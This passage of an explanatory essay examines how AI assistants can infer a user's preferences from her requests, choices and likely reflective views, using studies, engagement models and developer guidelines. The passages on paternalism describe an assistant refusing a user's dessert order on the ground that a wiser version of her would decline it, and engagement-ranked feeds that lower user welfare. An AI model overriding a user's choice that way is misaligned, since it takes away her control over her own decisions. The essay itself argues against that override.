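Each participant's bonus came from one randomly selected choice, either their own or an AI's, so they had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5 predict the 13 new choices from different information.

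| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices where one lottery was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose. The instructions added 6 points to that baseline, and the choices added 9. Two choices improved accuracy as much as the instructions did, provided they came from pairs without an obvious answer.

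The two AIs' predictions conflicted on 25% of the questions, even though their accuracy differed by only 3 points. One of them had to be right in each conflict, so the AI given the choices must have been right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts, and the AI given the instructions in about 11. If this carries over to food, Dana's orders are only a slightly better guide than her setting when the two disagree.

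Many of the new lotteries were close variants of the old ones, which favours learning from choices. But instructions can cover situations that have not come up before. An assistant can learn little from Dana's train journeys about which hotel she would like, but if she has told it "I can't sleep with traffic noise", it can use that the first time she books one.

Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people who departed from the standard economic theory of risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of options divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so the theory implies the preference should stay the same. Many people switch, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Among participants who showed no such patterns, choices and instructions worked about equally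 well. Each additional pattern, up to four, lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions but only 2.6 with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

The researchers attribute the overall gap largely to people's difficulty in putting preferences into words. Claude's instructions closed most of the gap, so a text can hold nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. But Claude worked out its instructions from those choices, so the gap could also arise because people hadn't noticed what their own choices had in common. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

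The AI based on participants' choices made better predictions for 46% of them, the AI based on their instructions did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the more accurate AI, which is not reliably better than chance. With only 13 questions, however, one lucky prediction could put an AI ahead, so there may often have been little difference to notice. Part of the participants' mistake was expecting a much larger difference than there was.

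An assistant that has both kinds of information must also weigh them. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Dana's setting for home cooking could therefore affect one assistant's choices more than another's, even if both knew the same things about her.

### Urgent emails and difficult ones

Knowing when a person wants help is especially useful to a proactive assistant. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. The researchers had GPT-5 write 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which email in each they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. Afterwards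 they ranked the four features by importance.

Effort predicted participants' choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the scenarios, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06 against 2.18 for effort. The ranks were close, so people recognised that effort mattered, and the paper overstates the mismatch by calling it a complete inversion.

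They may also have been partly right about urgency. The correlation pools everyone's choices, so opposite preferences could cancel out. For example, half the participants might have wanted help with urgent emails to meet a deadline, while the other half preferred to write them themselves. Urgency may also matter only for some emails. Participants wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unfamiliar ones, although the study was too small to establish this pattern.

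Lai and colleagues then tested rules for predicting which email a person would choose:

| Basis of the rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own rankings | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

They conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour instead of asking people to fill in settings. The comparison only modestly supports this, because the weights of 40% and 30% make a tiny difference in average rank look large, and the weights based on choices seem to come from the same choices that the rule then predicted.

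The researchers offer two reasons why people might overrate urgency. Urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. As evidence, they cite that urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave straight after a choice but in 66% of their reflections at the end. But each reflection covered nearly three times as many themes, and urgency's share of everything people mentioned rose only from about 20% to 24%.

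### Broad priorities and concrete requests

Whether people's statements match their behaviour also depends on what researchers compare those statements with. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers were, for example, factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Most conversations began with several models answering the same message, so the researchers could compare responses on the same topic.

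| What people expressed | What the researchers compared it with | Did the two match? |
|---|---|---|
| How much an attribute mattered | Ratings of responses with words or features meant to indicate that attribute | Hardly, on average |
| How much an attribute mattered | Ratings of responses from models that other participants found strong on it | Yes, modestly |
| How much each attribute mattered relative to the others | How strongly length affected their ratings | No detectable link |
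| Requests for shorter or longer answers in other conversations | How strongly length affected their ratings | Yes |

The poor match in the top row may be mostly due to the measures. For example, the researchers measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, but these counts were only weakly related to how factual participants found a response. People who said they valued factual answers did tend to prefer models that others considered factual, though the effect was small, at less than one point for a typical difference in both how much people valued factual answers and how factual others considered the model.

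Length had a much larger effect. A response one standard deviation longer than its alternatives scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal, but the survey had no question about length. Length raised scores less among people who had requested shorter answers, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. So an assistant would probably learn more by asking Dana whether she wants a two-line answer than by asking how much she values clarity.

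Chen and colleagues also tested whether such information helps predict which of two responses a person will prefer. A model based on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they liked long answers, but half had six or fewer conversations, too few to estimate an individual's taste well.

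Ellis and Huang learned something useful from only two choices because they had designed the lotteries to bring out differences between people. Everyday choices rarely reveal those differences as well. If Dana picks the better of two restaurants at the same price, her assistant learns almost nothing about her in particular.

### How well people predict each other

People who have known someone for years also find these predictions hard. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where a surrogate, either a relative or someone else the patient chose, may have to decide on treatment when the patient no longer can. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were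 right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin appointed by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, lists studies with a median agreement of 71%.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, compares surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. It uses no information about the individual, yet it was as accurate as the surrogates. The comparison covered only some of the scenarios, and these were probably easier than average.

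Couples predicting each other's tastes face a similar problem. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, had 58 couples rate 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predict their partner's ratings. They got 40% exactly right, compared with 25% for guessing. Here are several results beside what a predictor would have scored by going with the majority:

| Prediction | By someone who knows the person | From what most people want |
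|---|---|---|
| Life-saving treatment, selected scenarios | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| A clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | 96% | 97.5% |
| A partner's ratings, younger couples | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| A partner's ratings, older couples | 36.5% | 44.1% |

The stroke figures come from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*. Nearly all of its 200 patients wanted the drug, so high accuracy was easy to achieve. Of the five who did not want it, surrogates identified only one. A predictor can therefore be 96% accurate overall and still be nearly useless to anyone whose wishes are unusual. An assistant trained on what most people like could have the same weakness.

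The majority scores for couples use the study's own ratings, which a predictor would not normally have in advance. Even so, knowing someone well added little, partly because people often predict what they would want themselves. Partners predicted correctly on 57% of the items where their tastes agreed, but on only 31% of those where they differed.

The people whose tastes they were predicting were also inconsistent. When participants rated the same items again six to eight weeks later, they gave the same rating only 53% of the time, so even a perfect copy of their first ratings would have predicted barely half of the second ones. It is therefore unrealistic to expect 100% accuracy from an AI or a spouse, but we can't use these percentages to judge whether an AI would outperform a spouse, because the tasks differ.

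### Familiarity and confidence

The couples in Scheibehenne and colleagues' study expected about 62% of their predictions to be right, but only 40% were. Older couples, who had been together for 41 years on average, were as confident as couples who had been together for two years, but less accurate.

A much larger study later found the opposite effect on accuracy. *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) surveyed 2,854 people in a nationally representative German sample and found that those in longer relationships were slightly better at predicting their partner's taste in common foods. Thirty more years together reduced the average error by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The paper also cites an analysis of 27 studies that found no link between accuracy and relationship length. In general, long relationships don't seem to make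 people worse at predicting each other, but they help very little.

People can become more confident in their predictions about someone without becoming more accurate. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to predict the other's answers about favourite activities, abilities, self-esteem and sexual history. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, but they were not reliably more accurate. Another study in the paper, which followed college roommates over time, also found that confidence often did not match accuracy.

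Swann and Gill attribute this to the richness of people's impressions. Someone who knows that a partner goes to church and gives to charity has a detailed and coherent picture of a good person. That picture can make them more confident in their beliefs about the partner's sexual history, although neither fact is good evidence of it. An assistant with thousands of Dana's emails could make the same error if it treated the size of her profile as a reason to trust its predictions.

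Familiarity with a partner can keep people from using better information about them. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, gave people feedback about what their partner thought of particular products. Participants took in the feedback but relied instead on older, less relevant knowledge of their partner. According to DeNoon's CBS News account, people guessed well only when they and their partner liked the same things.

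In medicine, the evidence on familiarity is more mixed. The 2006 review found that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, describes evidence that such talks only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates drew confidence from earlier conversations but could not entirely set aside their own wishes. Two studies in the dementia review, however, found that conversation helped. In one, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team.

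This last result suggests that what people talk about may matter more than how long they have known each other. It would make sense for an assistant to base its confidence on how often its earlier predictions of the same kind were right. Correctly predicting which train Dana wants 50 times is a reason to trust it with trains, but not with presents for her father.

### Asking for a gift and getting something else

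Gift givers try to anticipate what the recipient will like, sometimes after the recipient has already said what they want. Stanford GSB's *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* gives the example of a husband who asks for a woodworking router and a wife who thinks good seats at a football match would impress him more. *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies in which recipients appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they had not. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally, because they overestimated how thoughtful an unrequested gift would seem.

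This result needs some caution. Questions about the data in some of Gino's papers led several of her co-authors to start Many Co-Authors, which collects information about the data behind all the papers she wrote with others. The project does not vet this information, and a paper's inclusion does not mean anything is wrong with it. There also appears to be no direct replication of the gift studies.

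*Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive* (2016) reports five other studies, which used gift registries. When recipients would know who had chosen a gift, close friends were more likely than distant ones to ignore the list and pick something that showed how well they knew the recipient. This suggests a motive for departing from a clear request, though it doesn't test whether recipients were disappointed. An assistant has no friendship to prove, but its designers may want it to seem perceptive, and ignoring what Dana asked for in favour of a clever guess would be a poor way to achieve that.

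### Why a request and a prediction differ

Suppose Dana asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and her assistant predicts that she would rather pay €40 more to fly direct. The mismatch could have at least five causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What may have happened | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor wording | She meant the cheapest flight without a six-hour stopover | Show her both flights, with prices and travel times |
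| Poor self-knowledge | She thinks of herself as thrifty but nearly always pays to avoid a stopover | Mention her past choices and let her decide |
| A preference formed only when asked | She has never weighed a stopover against €40 | Present the options evenly and treat her answer as provisional |
| Change over time | She used to pay for direct flights but is now saving for a flat | Rely on the request and update the old belief |
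| The assistant's error | Her employer paid for the earlier flights | Book the cheapest flight and correct its beliefs about her |

The evidence that poor wording matters is fairly good. Claude's descriptions of people's choices predicted almost as well as the choices themselves, and people's requests about length were informative, while their broad priorities were not. An assistant could draft such a description from Dana's choices and let her correct it. She might recognise "you pay up to about €50 to avoid a stopover" as true even if she would never have written it. Ellis and Huang did not show people the AI's descriptions, so we don't know how often people would have agreed with them.

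Poor self-knowledge is harder to establish. The email study suggests that people can misjudge why they want help, but its pooled results can't show how many did. Lai and colleagues recommend showing people the patterns in their behaviour. This seems sensible as long as the assistant presents the patterns as a record of what people did, not as a conclusion about what they prefer. Someone who reads that she "prefers direct flights" may accept this just because the assistant seems well informed.

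Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people construct preferences when asked, so their answers depend partly on the question. But in a passage quoted in Roblog's *Predicting consumer choices* (2022), David Gal and Itamar Simonson say that some people have strong, stable and precise preferences, such as always buying the same kind of milk, and that asking them works well. If Dana has never thought about stopovers, she has no settled preference for her assistant to discover, and by suggesting the direct flight first, the assistant could help create the preference it predicted.

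An answer may also differ from last month's because the person has changed. The differences between ratings that couples gave six to eight weeks apart probably reflect both real changes and unformed preferences. As with Dana's change of diet, one surprising choice is not enough to tell which is the cause.

The predictor can also be wrong, as surrogates and partners often are when they assume that others share their tastes. In the lottery study, a standard economic model fitted to each person's choices was right 75% of the time, about the same as Claude, so poor use of the evidence was probably not the main problem. The errors may come mostly from people's inconsistency and from having few choices to learn from.

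An assistant can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make by looking at behaviour alone, so it often won't know which cause applies. It can still check for its own errors before questioning Dana's account of herself. Looking up who paid for the earlier flights takes no effort from her, but being told that she doesn't know what she wants is annoying, especially if the assistant is wrong.

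### Accurate predictions of bad choices

A correct prediction of what someone will choose does not show that the choice is good for them. In Ellis and Huang's study, a prediction counted as correct whenever it matched the participant's choice. In some pairs of lotteries, one was at least as good as the other in every respect. If a participant misread the screen and chose the worse one, the AI could score a point only by predicting the mistake. An AI that followed the instruction "choose whatever pays most on average" might have earned that participant more money but scored lower.

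The email study has the same limitation. People preferred help with emails that took more effort, but nobody tested whether the AI's drafts were good, or whether some participants would have been better off working through a difficult reply themselves. The three 2026 studies also didn't measure whether people were later glad of their choices. A surrogate's purpose is to match the patient's choice, because the law often directs surrogates to decide as the patient would have, but Dana hasn't given her assistant a similar instruction about pizza.

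## Which preference to serve when they conflict

Suppose Dana told her assistant in March, "Help me eat less sugar." On eight of the ten Fridays since, she has added a tiramisu to her dinner order. This Friday she picks a lasagne and says nothing about dessert. The assistant prepares the order for her to approve, so it has to include the tiramisu, leave it out, or bring it up with her.

Whichever option the assistant chooses will affect what Dana eats. She has to remove the tiramisu if it's already in the order or add it if it isn't, and people often leave such things as they find them.

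| What the assistant follows | What it does this Friday |
|---|---|
| Her expressed preference | Leaves the tiramisu out |
| Her revealed preference | Adds the tiramisu |
| Her reflective preference | Does what she would endorse on reflection, which may be to leave it out |
| Norms for a good assistant | Leaves it out, makes it easy to add, and perhaps mentions her request |

The assistant should first check whether the preferences actually conflict. If Dana used to eat dessert every day and now has it only on Fridays, she is already eating much less sugar, and the tiramisu may be part of her plan. From here on, let's assume the rest of her week hasn't changed since March.

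### Following her request

Dana's request is the only evidence she intended the assistant to act on. If it leaves out the tiramisu and she objects, she knows which instruction to change, but she may not know what it has inferred from her orders. Following her request is probably almost as accurate as relying on her orders, since people's earlier choices have predicted their later ones only slightly better than their instructions did.

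But she didn't say how much less sugar she wants, or whether Fridays count. She may also have made the request after a large lunch, when giving up dessert seemed easy.

People also express different preferences at different times. If Dana says on Friday evening, "And a tiramisu, please," that request is newer and more specific than the preference she expressed in March, and most people would expect the assistant to add the tiramisu. But suppose she had said in March, "Don't let me order dessert, even if I ask." People do make such arrangements. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at six. The assistant would then have two clear instructions from Dana and would need some other principle to choose between them.

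### Following her orders

One reason to go by Dana's orders is that she pays for the tiramisu and eats it, whereas she can say she wants less sugar without giving anything up. An assistant that follows her orders also avoids judging how she ought to live. If she keeps choosing dessert, perhaps she likes it more than she cares about cutting sugar, and her request in March was just something people say without really meaning it.

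In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose according to a moral rule or a social convention instead of their own preference. For example, Dana might order dessert because her father doesn't like to eat his alone. Sen also argued that economists had underrated talking to people as a way to learn what they want.

John Beshears and colleagues, in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), distinguished the preferences that would explain a person's choices from those that represent the person's actual interests. They named five circumstances in which the two are more likely to differ: the person chooses passively, the options are complicated, the person has little experience with them, someone is marketing them, or the choice trades the present against the future. Tiramisu is a simple product that Dana knows well, but the restaurant's app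 may show her a picture of it just before she pays, and she enjoys the taste now while any harm comes later.

Peysakhovich worked out how this last circumstance affects an observer's inferences. In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive part of the person gives the doughnut a reward of 1 and the kale 0. The deliberate part gives the doughnut −1 and the kale 1, but choosing kale takes self-control, which subtracts ψ (psi) from its value. The kale is worth 1 − ψ overall and the doughnut −1, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2.

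If the person is choosing today what to eat tomorrow, both parts discount the reward, but the impulsive part discounts it more. With the discount factors from Peysakhovich's simulations, 0.6 for the impulsive part and 0.99 for the deliberate part, the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would eat the doughnut today but order kale for tomorrow. Similarly, Dana might turn down Friday's tiramisu if the assistant asked her on Thursday but accept it if asked on Friday evening.

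Peysakhovich then simulated people with these two parts walking around a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie. Many took a detour to avoid the doughnut, but those who started close to it ate it. A standard method that assumes rational choice inferred that they liked doughnuts, so an assistant using it might offer them more. A method that allowed for both parts correctly inferred that only the impulsive part liked doughnuts when it made the right assumption about whether that part expects to get its way later or foresees that the deliberate part will step in. With the wrong assumption, it sometimes failed.

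Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, offer a partial defence of learning from choices. In their model, the deliberate system makes the choice with probability α (alpha) and always picks its favourite. Otherwise the impulsive system chooses at random, in proportion to each option's appeal:

P(option) = (1 − α) × its appeal ÷ total appeal of all options, plus α if it is the deliberate favourite

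They proved that an observer can recover the deliberate ranking, the appeal of each option and α just from how often a person picks each option when offered two or three at a time. In an example with invented numbers, Dana's α is 0.3, and the appeal is 6 for tiramisu, 3 for fruit salad and 1 for no dessert. On reflection, she likes no dessert best and tiramisu least.

| Options | Tiramisu | Fruit salad | No dessert |
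|---|---|---|---|
| Tiramisu or fruit salad | 47% | 53% | not offered |
| All three | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Adding "no dessert" barely changes tiramisu's share but cuts fruit salad's by more than half. If Dana always chose impulsively, both shares would have shrunk by the same proportion. The difference shows that her deliberate choices have moved from fruit salad to no dessert, even though she still picks tiramisu most often.

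The observer can tell this only by assuming that the model is right, because wants can't be separated from mistakes by behaviour alone. The observer would also need to see many choices from varied menus, but Dana has made ten, probably from much the same menu. Even if the assistant knew her deliberate preference, it would still have to decide whether it should follow it.

### Why more use can mean less welfare

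Relying on a user's behaviour becomes riskier when a system can change what it offers to get more of that behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Their model assumes the platform, like the host, is only trying to please.

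Suppose Dana watches short dessert videos while she waits for her dinner. In the model, her impulsive and deliberate selves take turns:

1. After each video, her impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, the video has hooked it, and she starts the next one without thinking.
2. Otherwise her deliberate self decides whether to go on.
3. While her deliberate self is still interested, each video is worth v to it on average. After each one, its interest continues with probability q. Once the interest has gone, further videos are worth nothing.
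4. Every video also costs W, the value of what she could have done with the time.

On average she wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos, and then watches another p ÷ (1 − p) because she is hooked. This gives

use = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Her deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and keeps it closed if her welfare would be negative. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75.

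| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Each extra video adds 1 to her use and subtracts W from her welfare. As long as her welfare is above zero, raising p increases her use. Use therefore peaks where her welfare reaches zero, and if the platform raises p any further, she quits. If the platform treats use as a sign of satisfaction, she will seem more and more satisfied until she quits.

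More use isn't always bad, though. If the platform instead made better videos, with v at 2.2 and q at 0.8, and p stayed at 0, Dana would watch five and her welfare would rise to 6. In the table, she also watches five when p is 0.5, but her welfare is 3. The platform can't distinguish these cases by how much she watches.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are, or how long they had meant to stay. The platform could also check whether fewer people come back while those who return stay longer. Or it could insert a break, which gives the deliberate self a chance to decide. Someone who is still interested will carry on, so if many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

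Before Dana pays, the assistant could ask whether she wants the tiramisu, and the question could work like a break. If she takes it out, her earlier orders were probably more impulsive than they looked. If she keeps it, that is some evidence she wants it even when she stops to think. One answer would not prove much, because she might say no just to seem consistent.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

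Social media companies face the same choice on a much larger scale. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied it with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

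The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the latest tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
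| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the algorithm favoured angry tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with the latest tweets, so for political tweets, time spent conflicted with stated preferences.

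The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see. It had less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all the reduction in partisan content came from dropping tweets by political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

This part of the study was exploratory, and each feed had only about 20 tweets to draw on, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A platform with more tweets to choose from might find polite ones from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

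Milli and colleagues also tried a version with a tie-break. When someone rated several tweets equally, it ranked those without hostility towards a political group higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The researchers chose the standard for breaking ties, so applying it is closer to following a norm than to following anyone's preference.

### Following what she would want on reflection

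An assistant that follows reflective preference can discount careless requests and impulsive orders. Philosophers have used similar ideas to explain what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

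A better-informed Dana would know what sugar does to her health, but she would also know how much she enjoys her Friday tiramisu. She might decide to keep it and give up the sugar in her coffee. An assistant that assumes people always choose restraint when they reflect may be following someone else's idea of a healthy life instead of Dana's.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one person could take in all the information such accounts require. To compare two lives fully, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, but living one can change how you experience the other. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that all this information might change someone so much that it is unclear why the new person's judgement should have authority over the original person. Both objections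 matter less for choosing a dessert than for choosing a career, since Dana has already tried Fridays with and without tiramisu. In practice, though, the assistant can't consult a better-informed Dana and has to guess what she would say.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences work best when someone's wants change because of new facts, but values can also change without new facts. If Dana takes up baking and comes to care about desserts as a craft, she is no better informed than she was as a dieter, so full information can't settle whether the assistant should serve her old preferences or her new ones.

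Serving reflective preferences can also lead to paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. If the assistant refuses to order the tiramisu because a wiser Dana would decline it, it puts a hypothetical Dana's preference above the real Dana's choice. The assistant's guess may also be wrong, and Dana can't show that it is, because the assistant can dismiss any objection as impulsive.

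The assistant can avoid this by asking or reminding her without overriding her. It might say, "You asked me to help you eat less sugar. Would you like the tiramisu tonight?" Dana can then consider both her goal and the dessert, and order whatever she likes. The reminder has to be short, and the assistant has to accept her answer. If it added a calorie count and asked "Are you sure?" every week, it would wear her down.

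This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it gives reflective preference a smaller role. An assistant that asks Dana and then does as she says is following a preference she expressed when she had a chance to think. Her likely reflective preference gives the assistant a reason to ask, but she decides what happens.

The timing of the question still matters, since Dana may answer differently on Thursday and on Friday. A designer who always has the assistant ask the day before favours her considered preference, so it would be better to let her choose when it asks. She can also tell the assistant to hold her to Thursday's answer, and it would then be following her instructions if it refused her dessert on Friday. Even so, she should be able to cancel that arrangement, perhaps after a day's delay.

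### Following the norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences as such. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and change them with time and circumstances. An assistant that treats preferences as the final goal cannot choose between conflicting ones, or recognise when an addictive environment has shaped them.

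They describe several things that a good assistant does, which we can apply to Dana:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what she wants, and it is careful about carrying a preference from one situation to another. Eight desserts with dinner don't show that she wants a pastry at breakfast.
- When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better.
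- It respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating her.
- It respects other people. If the tiramisu were for her father, her diet would be beside the point.

An assistant guided by these norms could leave out the tiramisu because she asked for help, show her where to add it, and stop mentioning sugar if she says she no longer cares.

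These norms are vague, and people could use them to justify quite different behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can train a system on people's judgements of good assistance without first turning the norms into formulas. Developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters apply a standard and may not want that answer for themselves.

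Who should set the standard is less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say everyone with a stake should negotiate it, but a restaurant, a dietitian and Dana could easily disagree about how a good assistant handles dessert, and the restaurant may be paying for the app. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the assistant still needs to learn what Dana wants. In practice, then, the standard mostly determines how the assistant weighs her words, her orders and its guess about her considered view.

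The paper allows simpler methods for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, because people usually know how to trade off price against quality. That seems right for choosing between two brands of rice, but it is less convincing for dessert, where the same person may weigh pleasure and health differently from day to day.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have written down some of these norms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, lists five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help. The examples in the middle column are Anthropic's own.

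| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example | Applied to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | She wants a lasagne |
| Final goals: the reasons behind the request | Someone fixing one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs | She wants to eat less sugar |
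| Background desiderata: standards the person expects but might never mention | Keep to the programming language already in use | Order from the usual restaurant |
| Autonomy: the person's right to decide about their own life | Claude can disagree with how someone wants a bug fixed, but should still do it their way | If she asks for tiramisu, order it |
| Wellbeing: the person's long-term flourishing | Notice the stress of someone who may lose their job over a bug | Take her health and her enjoyment seriously |

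Claude should point out a bug that nobody asked about, but should not necessarily fix it. It could handle the tiramisu the same way, by mentioning Dana's request without making the decision for her.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what people "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It warns against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By the same reasoning, an assistant has more reason to mention sugar to Dana than to someone who never brought it up.

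OpenAI puts more emphasis on whose instructions count. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which take priority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own views of what is good for society, because the company values human autonomy. This ranking can settle a conflict between the restaurant's instructions and Dana's, but it doesn't settle the one between Dana's request for less sugar and Dana's orders for tiramisu, because both come from the same person.

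OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which is closer to her case, says that models should help users make their own best decisions, much as a high-integrity human assistant would. They should try to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details, and give critical feedback where appropriate, without steering the user towards an agenda.

Neither company's rules include a formula for weighing a request from March against eight desserts, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. Both do give reasons for raising the subject with Dana when her wishes are unclear and for respecting her answer. They leave more room for judgement about whether to ask again next Friday if she says yes to the tiramisu tonight.

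## Why a correct inference can still be unwelcome

Suppose Dana is looking for another job. Three "dentist" appointments in her calendar list the addresses of other companies, and her assistant correctly infers that she is going to interviews. While she is sharing her screen with her manager, a reminder to prepare for Thursday's interview pops up. The assistant is also right that she wants to prepare, but she could still object to it reading the addresses, inferring that she is interviewing, or showing the reminder where her manager could see it.

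The remedy depends on what she objects to. If she minds only that her manager saw the reminder, erasing what the assistant knows would deprive her of some useful help. If she never wanted the assistant to read the addresses, making it quieter would only hide from her that it had read them.

### Three complaints

*With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes a weekend with a test version of Siri Recap, the Apple feature that summarises talk near the watch. It summarised Cox's partner's therapy session, including specifics, and parts of a phone call that the partner took in another room. "Oh Jesus," the partner said on seeing the screen. Cox reports no mistakes in the summary of the session, but accuracy wouldn't make it more acceptable, because an accurate account of a therapy session reveals more than a garbled one.

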